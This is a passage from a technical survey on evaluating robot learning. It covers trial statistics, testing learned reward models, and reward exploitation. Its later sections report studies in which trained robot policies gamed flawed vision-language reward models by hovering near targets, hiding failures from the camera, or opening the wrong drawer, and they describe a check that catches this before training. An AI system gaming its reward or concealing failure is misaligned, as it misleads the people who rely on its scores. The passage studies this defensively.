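| Extra robot demonstrations that took as long to collect as the videos | Whether people should have spent the time steering the robot |
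| 200 extra demonstrations on the target robot | How close the videos come to the most suitable data |
| A test on a body absent from all the training data | Whether the result extends to new bodies |

If the robot reaches 60% with the videos, 40% without them, and 80% with 200 extra demonstrations of its own, the videos provided half of the possible gain. If it reaches 58% without them, they provided almost none. Kareer and colleagues compared human data with extra target-robot data in this way and found that the human data helped nearly as much on some tasks, but not on clearing a table.

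Human demonstrations are usually quicker to record than robot ones, as in Shi and colleagues' humanoid project, so comparing equal numbers of each can understate the value of human data. A fair count of collection time should also include fitting trackers, scanning objects and resetting the scene.

A held-out body, like those in Zakka and colleagues' X-MAGICAL tests, must not be used at any stage before the test, including training the visual network and choosing the settings. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that evidence for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of attempts. The same applies to bodies, so a hundred attempts with one unfamiliar gripper still test only one new body.

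### What ten attempts can show

Many real-robot results come from ten or 20 attempts. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

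For seven successes in ten, this gives $(0.892 \pm 0.343)/1.384$, or about 40% to 89%. For five in ten, it gives 24% to 76%, as in the table of intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). These results can't establish which policy is better. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference, but a direct test also shows no significant difference here. If 12 of the 20 attempts succeed and the policies are equally good, chance alone produces a gap of at least two successes about 65% of the time.

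Larger gaps can be uncertain too. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares a policy that made pancakes in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) with one that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). There is still an 11% probability that the second policy is better. The same percentages over more attempts would support a stronger conclusion, so papers should report the counts.

*RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task for conclusions about single tasks, which gives a confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a difference that took 80 attempts to establish with success-or-failure scoring but 18 with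 graded scores.

More attempts don't correct for a biased procedure. The same survey describes a protocol in which researchers write down the success criteria beforehand and someone else does the scoring. They use image overlays to put the objects in the same starting positions for each policy. They also alternate the policies within a session, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper affects all of the policies, and they don't reveal which one is running.

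The real-robot results in *The Imitator Game* illustrate both problems. Five successes in five attempts at one task would still give an interval of 57% to 100%. Pooling the results helps. With ten demonstrations, XSkill succeeded in 56% of 75 attempts at L2 and 29% of 75 at L3, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But those attempts covered five tasks with one substitution each, so other substitutes might give a different result. XSkill also accounts for about two thirds of the four models' combined drop between those levels, and the success rate of one other model didn't drop.

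### Scoring failed attempts

A learned reward needs its own tests, because it can score every successful video correctly and still reward failure. *Adapt2Reward* (2024) notes that human video datasets rarely contain failures, so the tester usually has to record some on the robot. Liang and colleagues, who developed the reward model Robometer, distinguish three useful kinds:

- irreversible errors, such as spilling a drink
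- attempts that stall before finishing
- attempts that smoothly complete the wrong task.

For the pens, these could be an overturned cup, a gripper that stops above the cup, and pens in the wrong cup. A stalled attempt can look complete. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel. It gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer.

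A common test of an evaluator checks whether its score rises over time in successful videos, but a score that only measured elapsed time would pass perfectly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including failures and setbacks. One version of the RoboReward model had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time on successful videos, but detected only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress. The best evaluator overall, GPT-6.1 Sol, detected 36% of these moments when comparing pairs of images, but two thirds of the losses it reported were false alarms.

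Wrong destinations were especially difficult for the evaluators to judge because they look like progress. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Their final scores were more useful. Among attempts at the same task, the best evaluators picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time. A reward model may therefore be good enough to choose among finished attempts but too unreliable to guide every step of training.

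### When training exploits the reward

Reinforcement learning makes errors in the reward matter more, because it trains the policy to do whatever scores well. The test is to train a policy and compare its predicted success with its true success. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOLE-R1* on 40 tasks, with robots that started from random movement. Policies trained on scores from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro often earned high rewards without completing the task, sometimes because the model scored a blocked view as a successful lift. When they trained their own reward model without examples of realistic failures, policies learned to hover near the target or hide the failure from the camera.

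A rising success rate doesn't rule out this problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9. With the simulator's true measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and these failures hardly changed. The group then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row.

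| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

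The mathematics of training explains why both outcomes increased. If a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the initial policy $\pi_0$, the best policy makes an attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Initially, about 17% of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average score of 0.61. The remaining 69% averaged about 0.18. If every attempt got the average score for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts would increase even though they score slightly lower than successes, because both score well above the remaining failures.

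Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that takes place before training:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the learned reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, training will probably make them more common.

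For the drawers, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. In a cube-stacking task, however, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. In one layout, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks scored 0.55. The group predicted that training would increase wrong stacks, and it raised them from 20% to 69%. The check was correct in all nine of the group's studies, and the group had predicted seven of the results in advance. The studies covered only two tasks.

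If a reward was learned from videos of people, the attempts in step 1 should come from the robot that will use the reward. A gripper can fail in ways that no hand in the videos does, such as trying to lift five pens and dropping four.

The corrected reward in the table uses the simulator to remove credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the program puts back every object that the instruction doesn't name, renders the images again and scores the new ones. This wouldn't catch a robot that earns a high score by holding the right pens above the right cup, because the program doesn't move objects that the instruction names.
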